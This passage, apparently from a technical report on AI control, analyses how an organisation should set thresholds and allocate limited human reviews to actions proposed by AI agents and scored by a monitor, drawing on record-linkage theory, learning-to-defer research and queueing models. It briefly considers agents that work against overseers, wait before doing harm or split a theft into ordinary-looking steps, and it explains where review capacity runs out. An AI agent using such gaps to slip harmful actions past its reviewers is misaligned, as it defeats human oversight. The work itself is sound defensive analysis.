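Verykios, Elmagarmid and Moustakides (2001), in *Cost Optimal Record/Entity Matching*, built a similar model, which extends an earlier three-action version to any number of actions. Their proof that it minimizes cost is short. Each pattern of evidence adds its own separate amount to the total cost, so choosing the cheapest action for every pattern also minimizes the total. They also expressed the thresholds as likelihood ratios. For accept, reject and review, their formulas become:

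$$\text{lower} = \frac{r}{a-r}\times\frac{1-\text{base rate}}{\text{base rate}} \qquad\quad \text{upper} = \frac{b-r}{r}\times\frac{1-\text{base rate}}{\text{base rate}}$$

In the example, there are 999 harmless actions for each harmful one, so the second fraction is 999. The lower threshold is 1/999 × 999, or 1.0, and the upper one is 9 × 999, or 8,991. Band 2's likelihood ratio of 1.12 is just above the lower threshold, and band 5's ratio of 3,996 is well below the upper one.

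If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were harmful instead of 100, the second fraction would be 9,999, and both thresholds would rise tenfold, to about 10 and 90,000. The system would then accept band 2, and reviews would fall from 9,995 to about 1,010 a day. If 1,000 actions were harmful, both thresholds would fall about tenfold, and the system would reject band 5 automatically.

Limits on error rates don't depend on the base rate. Fellegi and Sunter pointed out that the base rate would matter under a general loss function. Under a 5% limit on λ, the organisation would keep reviewing band 2 even if it took about 8,900 reviews to find each harmful action there. Under the cost rule, it would stop reviewing that band because the reviewers' time is worth more elsewhere.

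But the cost rule depends on the base rate, which nobody knows for an agent that might be working against its overseers. Suppose the organisation had seen few harmful actions for months, estimated 10 a day and chosen band 2. If the agents then began attempting 100 a day, the system would automatically accept 15 of them instead of 5. An agent that waited before doing harm would benefit from the low estimate. It seems safer to set the base rate from a pessimistic assumption about the agents than from their recent record.

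The published tests offer little guidance for very low base rates. Verykios and colleagues classified a million simulated pairs of records using Tepping's costs. When a tenth of the pairs were matches, the total cost fell from about $109,000 with one field to about $3 with ten. The share of matches had no clear effect on the total cost, but they only tried shares from 10% to 50%, and the base rate in the running example is 0.1%.

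The rule also relies on the monitor's estimates of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. But an error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across a threshold. In the earlier example of correlated warning signs, the monitor reported a 29% chance of harm when the correct figure was under 5%. With thresholds at 0.1% and 90%, the action would go to review either way.

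### Stating the rule as a tolerance for error

An organisation can use the probability of an error as its threshold without first deciding how bad each kind of error is. Elections Canada keeps a register of the country's voters and updates it from other government files, at first using commercial software based on the Fellegi-Sunter theory. In *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (2018), a paper for a Statistics Canada symposium, Clayton Block of Elections Canada complained that the software's thresholds had no meaning outside the linkage process, so staff adjusted them by looking at the results.

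Block restated the rule in terms of the probability that a pair of records matches. The agency should link a pair if the probability of a false link is below one tolerance, declare a non-link if the probability of a missed link is below another, and otherwise defer the decision. (The printed formula seems to swap the two tolerances.) By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to the thresholds on the likelihood ratio if all the probabilities are correct.

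For an AI agent, the corresponding rule would be to accept an action if the chance that it is harmful is below, say, 0.1%. This is the cost rule with *r*/*a* written as a single number. It is easier to discuss than a likelihood ratio of 1.0, and it already takes the base rate into account. A tolerance of 0.1% for each action accepts all of band 1, which includes 5% of the harmful actions. A limit of 0.1% on λ would be much stricter, because the system could accept only one in every thousand harmful actions attempted.

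Elections Canada could use date of birth to estimate the probability that a pair of records matched. For a typical date of birth, Block reports that 98.77% of true matches agree on it, compared with 0.01% of non-matches. So if 30% of the pairs with some pattern of names and addresses agree on date of birth, about 30% of them must be matches. Organisations that monitor AI actions probably lack such a reliable sign of harm, since with one they would hardly need the rest of the monitor.

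Elections Canada could not realistically defer decisions, because it had too little time and information and did not want to burden voters. In that case, Block keeps the tolerance for one kind of error and leaves the other kind uncontrolled. The cost method does better here because its single cut at *b*/(*a* + *b*) still takes both kinds of error into account.

### Whether to put a price on irreversible harm

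Elections Canada considers a false link worse than a missed one, partly because it is harder to correct. A false link can corrupt a voter's record, whereas later information, such as a new address, often fixes a missed link. In AI control, accepting a harmful action is usually the error that may be impossible to correct. This makes *a* the most important value in the calculation and the hardest to estimate.

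Tepping acknowledged that estimates of the less tangible losses from errors may depend largely on judgment, but thought that even rough guesses were extremely useful. That seems right for magazine subscriptions, where a publisher that misjudges the cost of annoying a subscriber loses a little money and can revise the figure from its records. No such records exist for rare, irreversible harm, and reasonable people could disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much weight to give it. In the running example, that difference would be enough to produce completely different policies.

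| Cost of accepting a harmful action (*a*) | Lower threshold | Reviews per day | Harmful actions accepted automatically per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1% | 1,085 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,995 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 0 |

This is one argument for a hard limit on such harm. People who could never agree on a price might still agree that the system should automatically accept no more than 5% of harmful actions. Also, minimizing expected cost makes most sense when losses average out over many days, which they cannot do if one of them destroys the organisation. A limit also stays fixed when circumstances change. If a review came to cost 2 instead of 1, perhaps because engineers' salaries had gone up, the cost rule would accept band 2, and λ would rise from 5% to 15%. Some people would say that protection against serious harm should not weaken for that reason.

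The main objection is that a limit implies a cost of error anyway. In the example, a 5% limit on λ means reviewing band 2, which takes 891 reviews for each harmful action, but not band 1, which would take 18,001. An organisation that chooses this limit is acting as if accepting a harmful action cost between 891 and 18,001 reviews. The 0.05% limit on μ implies an exact cost. It requires the system to reject part of band 4 and review the rest, which minimizes cost only if blocking a harmless action is exactly as bad as one and a third reviews, or about 13 minutes of a reviewer's time. An organisation that thought *b* was 10 would presumably not choose this limit if it saw the calculation.

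Chow proved a general version of this in 1970. On a plot of the lowest achievable error rate against the amount of review, the slope at any point is the threshold *t*. If *t* is 0.01, for example, reviewing another 100 cases prevents about one error. Choosing a point on the curve therefore sets how many extra reviews are acceptable to prevent one more error. Fellegi and Sunter suggested that the losses from different actions could guide the choice of limits.

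Any error limit above zero implies a finite cost for each error, and a limit of zero is rarely practical. In 1957, Chow described an error-free reading machine that can identify a character only when no other character could have produced the same signal. Every band in the running example contains both harmful and harmless actions, so an error-free system would send all 100,000 actions to review.

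The 5% limit implies that catching one more harmful action is worth at least 891 reviews. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the same limit would imply at least 8,900. A critic would call this inconsistent, but a defender of limits could answer that the limit is a commitment to catch a certain share of attempts, however rare they are, and was never a judgment about how many reviews each catch is worth. That commitment is easier to justify when the base rate is unknown and an adversary can change it.

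The objection still seems strong enough that an organisation should calculate the price its limits imply and ask whether it would pay it. If it would not, either the limit is wrong or the organisation has undervalued the harm. The calculation is easy once the organisation knows or assumes how many harmful and harmless actions fall in each band.

The two methods can also cover different actions. Suppose that 50 of the 100,000 daily actions could do irreversible damage, such as deleting backups or changing who has access to the payment system. Reviewing all 50, whatever their scores, would use a tenth of the available reviews, and nobody would have to put a price on losing the backups. The organisation could then set prices for errors on the other 99,950. But this depends on recognizing the dangerous actions by their type, which would not work for a theft that an agent carries out in several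 ordinary-looking steps.

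## Choosing which cases get the available reviews

Both rules send about 10,000 actions a day to review, but the reviewers can check only 500. The organisation has to decide which actions they check and what happens to the other 95% or so.

### Loosening an error limit

One answer is to loosen a limit until the reviewers can handle the workload. If the organisation keeps μ at 0.05%, the system still rejects band 5 and 44% of band 4, which leaves 67 actions in band 4 for the reviewers. The other 433 reviews go to band 3. The system has to accept the remaining 482 actions in band 3, along with all of bands 1 and 2. The accepted actions include about 23 harmful ones, so λ rises from 5% to about 23%.

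The organisation could instead keep λ at 5% and loosen μ. The system would then accept only band 1, send 500 actions from band 2 to review and reject the other 9,495. It would block about 9,400 harmless actions a day instead of 50, and μ would rise to 9.4%.

Fellegi and Sunter's theorem doesn't favour either policy. To choose between them, the organisation needs the costs *a* and *b*.

### Raising the price of a review

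The cost rule charges only *r* for each review. But when there are only 500 reviews, using one on an action also means that some other action goes without. The organisation can allow for this by adding an extra charge *t* to *r* and raising it until the rule sends only 500 actions to review. The thresholds become:

$$\text{lower} = \frac{r+t}{a} \qquad\quad \text{upper} = 1-\frac{r+t}{b}$$

With *a* at 1,000 and *b* at 10, the workload falls as follows.

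| *r* + *t* | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Bands in the review region | Reviews per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0.10% | 90% | 2 to 5 | 9,995 |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 85% | 3 to 5 | 1,085 |
| 5 | 0.50% | 50% | 3 and 4 | 1,035 |
| 8 | 0.80% | 20% | 3 | 915 |
| 9.84 | 0.98% | 1.64% | part of 3 | 500 |
| 9.90 | 0.99% | 0.99% | none | 0 |

As the charge rises, the review region shrinks from both sides towards *b*/(*a* + *b*), or 0.99%, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss. The most suspicious actions are among the first to leave the region, because the system can reject them automatically without losing much. Band 5 leaves at a charge of 2 and band 4 at 7.50.

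At a charge of 9.84, reviewing an action in band 3 gives the same loss as rejecting it, so the organisation can review as many of the 915 as it has capacity for. This charge is the *price of a review*, the loss that one more review would avoid when capacity is full. Economists call it a shadow price.

No other policy with at most 500 reviews has lower losses from errors. At this price, the rule minimises the sum of losses from errors and charges for reviews. Any other policy within the limit would have charges no higher than the rule's. If its losses from errors were lower, its sum would also be lower, which is impossible because the rule's sum is already the minimum.

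*UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in which some errors are worse than others, includes a similar proof that any feasible limit on unnecessary refusals is equivalent to a fixed penalty per refusal. Deciding borderline cases at random, with the right probability, makes the expected number of refusals equal the limit. In the example, the system could send each action in band 3 to review with a probability of 55%, which gives 500 reviews on average.

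The organisation can also find, by trial and error, how much benefit a review must offer to be worth using. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study several decision-makers, human or AI, who must each take a fixed share of the tasks. They prove that the best rule subtracts a penalty from each decision-maker's expected performance on a task and picks whoever has the highest result. Their algorithm estimates the penalties with a counter for each decision-maker, which rises when that decision-maker gets a task and falls slightly otherwise. For the reviewers in the example, the counter would rise by 0.995 with each review and fall by 0.005 with each automatic decision. If more than one in 200 actions went to review, the counter and the penalty would rise, making reviews less frequent until they returned to that rate.

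### What one review saves

The same answer follows from asking what each review is worth. A review prevents the loss that the automatic decision would otherwise cause. If the system would make the cheaper automatic decision, then a review of an action with probability *p* of harm saves

$$\min\{\,pa,\ (1-p)\,b\,\}$$

The table leaves out *r*, because the organisation pays its reviewers for the full day in any case.

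| Band | Accepting one action costs | Rejecting one action costs | One review saves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.06 | 10.00 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 9.99 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 16.39 | 9.84 | 9.84 |
| 4 | 250.00 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 800.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All 500 reviews should go to band 3. The actions in that band all have the same score, so the system picks which ones to review at random. It accepts bands 1 and 2 and rejects bands 4 and 5, along with the 415 unreviewed actions in band 3. Without reviewers, errors would cost 25,000 a day. The 500 reviews reduce that by 4,918.

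A *riskiest-first* queue would review the 50 actions in band 5, then the 120 in band 4, then 330 in band 3. This saves 4,246, which is 14% less than the *value-first* queue, which ranks actions by how much a review would save. Riskiest-first reviewers would see about 75 harmful actions a day, compared with 8 for value-first reviewers, but 70 of those 75 are in bands 4 and 5, where the system would have blocked them anyway.

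Even the 8 harmful actions that the value-first reviewers find would have been blocked without review. The system accepts the same 15 harmful actions a day with or without these reviews, and the benefit is that the reviewers release about 492 harmless actions. This follows from the costs, though it may disturb an organisation that employs reviewers to prevent serious harm. If *a* were 500, accepting an action in band 3 would cost less than rejecting it, and the same 500 reviews would stop about 8 harmful actions a day that would otherwise have run.

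Larger changes in *a* would move the reviews to other bands. If *a* were 10,000, accepting and rejecting would be equally bad at a *p* of 0.1%, and all the reviews would go to band 2. If *a* were 100, they would be equally bad at 9%, and the reviews would go to band 4, then band 5, then 330 actions in band 3. These are the same 500 cases as in the riskiest-first queue.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves the general result that, with room for *k* reviews, the best policy reviews the *k* cases with the largest expected savings, stopping early if the saving reaches zero. Each extra review saves no more than the one before. In the example, the first 915 reviews save 9.84 each, the next 120 save 7.50 each, the next 50 save 2.00 each, and the 8,910 after that save 1.12 each.

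These figures also indicate how many reviewers to employ. One more person, doing 48 reviews a day, would save 472 and cost 48. An organisation that believes its values for *a* and *b* should therefore more than double its staff, to about 23 reviewers, who could cover bands 3 to 5. If it can't find that many trusted engineers, the price measures how much it loses from the shortage. An organisation that could find them but doesn't want to probably doesn't believe its values for *a* and *b*.

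The value-first queue needs accurate estimates of *p* near the point where accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss. In the example, a monitor that confused 25% with 80% would do no damage, but one that confused 0.1% with 1.6% would waste most of the reviews. Yu and colleagues found that a better overall ranking may not help. Their classifier predicted, from weather and flow data, whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They counted a missed warm day as equal to 100 reviews and a false alarm as equal to three. They trained a second model to predict the classifier's errors, and it ranked them slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But its average loss was equal to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. The second model had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples,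 and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. When every method had to review the same number of days, one ranking had the lowest loss at 5% to 10% of days, another at 15% to 20% and a third at 30% to 50%.

### Why some actions in a band get a review and others don't

Some organisations might want to treat all actions with the same score alike. They could not then review band 3, because it has 915 actions and only 500 reviews are available. The best remaining choice would be to review all of bands 4 and 5, which would use 170 reviews and save 1,000 a day. The random draw in band 3 saves almost five times as much.

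A ban on random decisions also makes the best policy harder to find. With thousands of patterns of warning signs instead of five bands, the organisation would need to find the set of whole patterns that saves the most without exceeding 500 reviews. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of indivisible items that fits in a bag. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that finding the best non-random rule under a limit on human review is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

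If random decisions are allowed, the problem becomes a linear programme that can be solved with a generalisation of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the result behind Fellegi and Sunter's rule. The same framework covers limits on the number of reviews and on particular kinds of error. An organisation could therefore limit both λ and the number of reviews, provided that some policy meets both limits.

### Deciding what happens without a review

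An action's *fallback* is what happens to it when it would go to a reviewer but none is available. The savings so far are based on a fallback to whichever automatic decision has the lower expected loss. Other fallbacks can reverse the order of the queue.

If every action without a review runs, a review saves *pa*, the cost of accepting the action. This is 800 in band 5, 250 in band 4 and 16.39 in band 3, so riskiest-first is now the right order. This assumption fits trusted monitoring if every output that people don't audit goes ahead. It also fits any agent whose work the organisation cannot interrupt without a person's approval.

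Now suppose that every unreviewed action stays blocked. A review then saves (1 − *p*)*b*, which is highest for the least suspicious actions. Blocking every unreviewed action would be absurd for all 100,000 actions, but it may suit a small group, such as the 50 irreversible ones that the previous section set aside for guaranteed review. If half the reviewers were ill one day, the organisation might block any of the 50 that the remaining reviewers couldn't reach. Those reviewers should then start with the actions most likely to be harmless, since those are the most likely to be released.

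How unreviewed actions are handled can matter as much as the reviewers. If every unreviewed action runs, harmful actions cause a loss of 100,000 a day with no reviewers and about 24,600 with 500 riskiest-first reviews. With an automatic system that can also reject actions, the daily loss is 25,000 with no reviewers, and adding 500 value-first reviews reduces it to about 20,100.

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared two queues for moderating online comments. One sent moderators the comments that a model scored as most toxic, which was common practice. The other sent the comments the model was least certain about, those it gave a probability of being toxic closest to 50%. A simulated moderator gave the correct verdict on every comment it received, and the model's verdict stood for the rest. They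 trained the models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other comments from Wikipedia and from news sites, with the moderator reviewing between 0.1% and 20% of the total. The uncertainty queue gave better overall results for every model and at every level of review.

The savings formula predicts this when *a* and *b* are equal, because accepting and rejecting are then equally bad at 50%. When *a* and *b* differ, the queue should be centred elsewhere. In the running example, an uncertainty queue centred on 50% would pick band 4, then band 5, then part of band 3, and would save no more than the riskiest-first queue. Kivlichan and colleagues also note that moderators might need a mixture of the two queues if only a person could remove a comment. Unreviewed comments would then be accepted, so reviewing the most toxic ones would make the most difference.

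The fallback is also why the two rules treat the leftover actions in band 3 differently. With μ fixed at 0.05%, the error-limit rule has already used up its allowed wrong rejections on bands 4 and 5, so it accepts the leftovers. The cost rule rejects them because rejecting one has an expected cost of 9.84, compared with 16.39 for accepting it. Band 3 contains 60 harmless actions for each harmful one, so rejecting has the lower expected cost whenever *a* is more than 60 times *b*. In the example, *a* is 100 times *b*.

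The error limit implies a lower ratio. With 500 reviews and μ at 0.05%, the system splits band 4 between rejection and review, and band 3 between review and acceptance. Both splits can minimise cost only if rejecting an action in band 4 costs the same as accepting one in band 3:

$$0.75\,b = 0.0164\,a$$

This makes *a* about 46 times *b*. An organisation that thinks the true ratio of *a* to *b* is 100 should therefore loosen μ. At its own costs, it would lose about 23,400 a day to errors with the fitted limits, 3,300 more than with the cost rule. An organisation that thinks the ratio is below 60 should accept the leftovers.

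Human review can't be the fallback when reviews are already scarce, though it's easy to design a system that relies on it. Yu and colleagues designed theirs to treat the classifier as no better than a coin toss on unfamiliar data, which at their prices meant sending the case to a person. When they moved the system from the Columbia to ten other river stations, it flagged every day at every station. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, this was the cheapest of the tested policies at eight of the ten. But once they fixed the number of reviews, the guarantee no longer held, and the system ranked the cases hardly better than Chow's rule. An AI agent that starts a new kind of work could cause the same surge, so the organisation also needs an automatic decision for unfamiliar actions. Holding them until the next day only helps if fewer actions need review then.

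### Reviews that take different amounts of time

Ten minutes per review is an average. A reviewer may see at once that a command deletes the wrong folder, but need an hour to check a long change to a program. When review times differ, the organisation should rank actions by the loss avoided per minute of review and allocate its 5,000 minutes a day in that order.

Suppose reviews in band 4 take only five minutes because the evidence is clearer. They then save 1.50 per minute, compared with 0.98 in band 3, and should come first. The 120 reviews in band 4 take 600 minutes, which leaves 4,400 minutes, enough for 440 reviews in band 3. The total saving rises from 4,918 to 5,228.

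This ranking can go wrong when individual reviews are long, because a reviewer can't usefully do part of one. With one hour left, a reviewer might have to choose between a 40-minute review that would save 50 and two 30-minute reviews that would save 33 each. The 40-minute review saves more per minute but leaves 20 minutes unused, while the two shorter ones fill the hour and save 66. Finding the best combination is again a knapsack problem. Ranking by saving per minute falls short of the best combination by less than the saving from the first case that doesn't fit. This shortfall hardly matters when a day holds hundreds of short reviews, but it could matter for a few audits that each take days.

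### Reviews that do different amounts of good

Even when every unreviewed case goes ahead, the case most likely to be harmful is the best one to review only if all errors are equally harmful and a reviewer can correct them equally well. In the previous section, sabotage of a test script had an *a* of 100 and sabotage of a payment system had an *a* of 100,000. Accepting a band 4 action on the test script causes an average harm of 25, while accepting a band 2 action on the payment system causes an average harm of 112. The payment action should therefore be reviewed first, although it's over 200 times less likely to be harmful.

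In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested queues for checking answers written by language models, in which unreviewed answers reach the user. They built 720 answers from public collections of financial questions and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the other half each contained one of five kinds of planted error, such as a changed number or a claim broader than the evidence. Only 144 answers (20%) could be reviewed.

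Park and colleagues tested two review queues that used the same estimate of the risk that an answer was wrong. One ranked answers by risk alone, and the other by value, which is the risk multiplied by how easily the available evidence would allow a correction and by how serious that kind of error was. The two queues left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed, 0.605 for risk and 0.600 for value. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, 0.600 is the lowest share possible. But the queues selected different wrong answers, and fixed rules repaired about 43 of those in the risk queue compared with 102 in the value queue. The share of all wrong answers that remained after these repairs was 0.881 for risk and 0.716 for value.

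The result shows that two queues can catch the same number of errors and still differ in how much good they do. It is weaker evidence of how much an organisation would gain in practice, because the errors were artificial, no human reviewers took part, and the team set the values for ease of repair by hand. When the team raised the two ratings behind those values by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888 for the value queue, against 0.881). The repair rules were separate from the values used for ranking, but both depended on the kind of error.

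Weighted by severity, the share of error remaining was also higher for the value queue (0.668) than for the risk queue (0.549). The value queue included nearly all the changed numbers, which were easy to correct, and none of the claims that were too broad. In AI control, a reviewer can block a harmful action without knowing how to repair it, so ease of repair should matter much less. Priority should depend on whether a reviewer can recognise the harm and, most of all, on how bad the harm would be.

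### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers call the problem of dividing cases between a model and people *learning to defer*. Chow's rule depends only on the model's confidence. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed that the system also learn how well the person does, because a case the model is unsure about isn't worth passing on if the person is even more likely to get it wrong.

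Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied how to allocate a fixed amount of human effort across cases. They ranked cases by expected human error minus expected algorithmic error and gave the algorithm those where it had the greatest advantage. When they tested this on detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the cases between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and automating such cases freed doctors to give additional opinions on harder ones.

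Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem a standard formulation with a learned classifier that predicts the answer and a learned *rejector* that decides whether the classifier or the expert handles the case. Training them together lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep, since its mistakes on the others don't count.

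That is risky when reviews can run out. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that such a classifier will perform worst on the cases meant for people, and it has to decide those cases itself when too few people are available. In AI control, the fallback depends on the monitor's estimates for the same actions that people were supposed to review. The organisation should therefore train the monitor on the whole range of actions.

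Alves and colleagues also argue against deciding one case at a time, because the standard rule would send every case to one expert if that person were better than the model and all the other experts on every case. They instead collect cases for a period, such as a day, estimate how likely each expert is to be right about each one, and search for the best assignment within everyone's workload limits. Training this system takes only one expert's past decision per case, whereas the earlier methods they discuss needed every expert's decision on every case.

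They tested it on a public set of a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated fraud analysts. An alert model first picked out suspicious applications, and the system divided these among the analysts and a classifier. The system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios, it did significantly better than a standard method that passes a case to the next-best analyst when the first is full. Each analyst and the classifier had to take about a tenth of the alerts, so people handled about 90% of them. The experiment therefore mostly tested which person should review a case, while the harder question in the running example is which 0.5% of actions people should review at all.

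Later work builds limits on human review into training. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) sets a target for the share of cases that the AI handles alone. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) constrains how much work each expert and the AI receive, and uses expectation maximisation to handle missing expert judgments. For AI control, a limit that the organisation can change from day to day seems more useful than one fixed in training, because reviewers take holidays and agents' workloads change. The penalty assigned to each review can be raised without retraining.

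The price can also change within a day. The figure of 9.84 assumes that all 500 reviews are equally available to all the day's actions, but *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that when capacity is limited, the cost of passing a case to an expert depends on the current state of the system. When a reviewer is idle, one more review takes only that person's time, but when a queue has formed, it also delays every case behind it.

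## Running the review queue when cases arrive unevenly

Actions arrive one at a time, sometimes in bursts, and may have to wait for a reviewer, so an organisation with a quota of 500 reviews a day can't compare all the day's actions before reviewing any of them. A daily quota also doesn't specify when the reviewers work. If all ten or eleven worked the same eight-hour shift, they could meet the quota, but an action proposed at a random time would wait over five hours on average for the shift to start. If they spread their shifts around the clock, three or four of them would be on duty at any time.

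### Waiting time and workload

The simplest model of a queue gives this formula:

$$\text{mean time in the system} = \frac{1}{\text{service rate} - \text{arrival rate}}$$

Time in the system includes the wait and the review. For a team that can clear 500 cases per 24 hours, 450 arrivals a day give a mean time of 1/50 of a day, or about 29 minutes. With 490 arrivals, the mean is 1/10 of a day, or 2.4 hours. The last column of the table shows how much waiting one more case a day would add, including the delay to every case behind it.

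| Arrivals per day | Mean time in the system | Average number of cases in the system | Total delay added by one more case a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 14 minutes | 4 | 1.2 hours |
| 450 | 29 minutes | 9 | 4.8 hours |
| 475 | 58 minutes | 19 | 19 hours |
| 490 | 2.4 hours | 49 | 5 days |
| 499 | 24 hours | 499 | 500 days |

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that every case stays in the queue until it is reviewed. It gives a long-run average and works only when arrivals are below 500 a day. It also treats the team as a single reviewer who finishes a case every 2.9 minutes. With three or four people who each take ten minutes, the average would be about 33 minutes instead of 29. Real arrivals come in bursts, which usually makes the waits longer.

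The previous section's rule sent each action in band 3 to review with a probability of 55%, which gives an average of 500 reviews a day. In this model, that would leave reviewers no spare time to recover from a busy spell, and the queue would have no stable length, so the organisation has to aim for fewer reviews. Suppose that delaying one action by an hour is as bad as losing half a review, or five minutes of a reviewer's time. A review in band 3 saves 9.84, so it is worth adding cases until one more would cause about 20 hours of delay, which happens at about 475 cases a day.

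A rule based on the queue's length does much better. *Learning-Based Optimal Admission Control in a Single-Server Queuing System* builds on a model that Naor studied in 1969, in which every case is worth the same and the best policy is to admit cases until the queue reaches a fixed length. If the 915 actions in band 3 arrive at random over 24 hours, the best limit at these costs is eight cases in the system. Reviewers then complete about 498 cases a day instead of 475, and the mean time in the system falls from 58 minutes to 20. The system rejects any band 3 action that arrives when the limit has been reached, as it already did with the unreviewed actions in that band.

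### Lykouris and Weng's model

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) covers several types of case at once, with arrivals and staffing that change over time. The setting is a social network deciding which posts to keep. The paper cites figures from Facebook for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

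Time is divided into short periods, and at most one post arrives in each. The system can see the post's type but not how harmful the individual post is. It makes three decisions.

1. *Classify.* It keeps or removes the post at once, whichever has the lower expected loss for that type.
2. *Admit.* It decides whether the post should join the review queue.
3. *Schedule.* At the end of each period, it chooses which waiting post the reviewers should work on. If they find that the classification was wrong, they reverse it.

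Each post has a lifetime, the number of periods in which people would view it. A wrong classification causes a loss in each of those periods until a reviewer corrects it. If the expected loss per period is *h* and the lifetime is ℓ, an unreviewed post causes an expected loss of *h*ℓ. Reviewing it after *d* periods reduces that loss to *hd* but makes later posts wait longer.

According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically send a post to review if its estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed thresholds. They object that a type of post may look clearly harmless on average but vary so much that reviewing it prevents more loss than reviewing a borderline type whose posts are all much alike. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to how busy reviewers are. In the worst case, every post falls outside the thresholds and reviewers have nothing to do.

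Admitting every post doesn't work either. In the paper's example, one post arrives each period and the reviewers need two periods on average to finish one. An ideal policy would review half the posts without delay. Reviewing none would double the loss compared with that policy. If the system admits every post, the queue grows by one post every two periods, so the thousandth post waits about 1,000 periods. Once the wait is longer than a post's lifetime, every review comes too late to prevent loss.

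Their algorithm, BACID, admits a post if

$$\beta h\ell \ge \text{number of posts of the same type already waiting}$$

where β is one divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. With four types and lifetimes of 10,000 periods, β is 1/200. A post with an expected loss of 0.5 per period can join the queue if at most 25 posts of its type are waiting, and one with an expected loss of 0.1 only if at most five are. The queue length therefore acts as the price of a review, and it rises and falls without anybody having to calculate it. To schedule reviews, BACID multiplies each type's queue length by how quickly reviewers handle that type, picks the type with the highest result and takes its oldest post.

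Lykouris and Weng measure a policy by its *average regret*, which is how much more it loses per period than an ideal policy that reviews admitted posts without delay. For fixed thresholds, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the longest lifetime. They prove that BACID's regret grows no faster than the square root of the longest lifetime, and that no deterministic policy with an unchanging rule can improve on that rate in general. BACID needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing, but the bound weakens if the ideal policy may save up reviews over a longer stretch of time.

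They also simulated 500,000 periods in which staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. BACID's average regret stayed close to zero, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. One of those five was given the arrival rates and staffing for every period and adjusted its admissions to match. An organisation that sets different thresholds for day and night shifts would be doing something similar, and it would still need to watch the actual queue.

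The theory assumes that reviewers are always right, that the system knows each post's lifetime, and that a wrong decision does the same damage in every period. The last assumption suits a post that people keep reading, but not an agent that deletes a backup, because all the damage happens at once and no later review can reverse it.

### Two other models of limited reviewers

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, from October 2026, assigns a cost to waiting. A language model answers a question, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue of experts, who are assumed to be always right. The queue has a fixed number of places, and when it is full the system must accept the answer. The best policy defers a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of all the extra waiting it would cause.

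In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The queue holds up to eight questions, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, it would be worthwhile to defer any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. With it, the threshold is about 31% when the queue is empty and rises as the queue fills.

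The system starts without knowing how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and learns this only from the questions it defers to experts. Its regret, meaning its extra loss compared with a system that knew these accuracies from the start, grows at most with roughly the square root of the number of questions, and only logarithmically if the accuracies are clearly above or below the cut-offs. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, the algorithm generally beat versions that ignored the queue by a wide margin, except when the experts answered every question within the round, so that no queue could form. On the medical questions, the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, and a policy that treated the confidence as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm.

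This model tests a policy more strictly than Lykouris and Weng's does, because it compares the policy with the best one that faces the same queue. But its guarantees assume that questions arrive in a steady random pattern, whereas BACID's allow for bursts. It also doesn't let the system choose the order of reviews, as Lykouris and Weng's model does.

Wu and colleagues, whose limits on each decision-maker's share of tasks were described in the previous section, do not model waiting, and their system learns immediately whether a decision was right. In tests on images, text and tabular data, choosing the decision-maker by the task's features led to fewer errors than assigning tasks at random in the same shares. When two classifiers from different hospitals each took half of a set of medical images, the error rate was about 23%. It was 16% for an optimistic benchmark that had no limits on the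 shares and had already learned from the test images.

Limiting the share of actions sent to review doesn't limit the number of reviews when many actions arrive at once. The agents in the running example propose about 4,200 actions in an average hour, and 0.5% of those is 21 reviews, which the team can do. If the agents proposed 20,000 actions in one hour, 0.5% would be 100 reviews.

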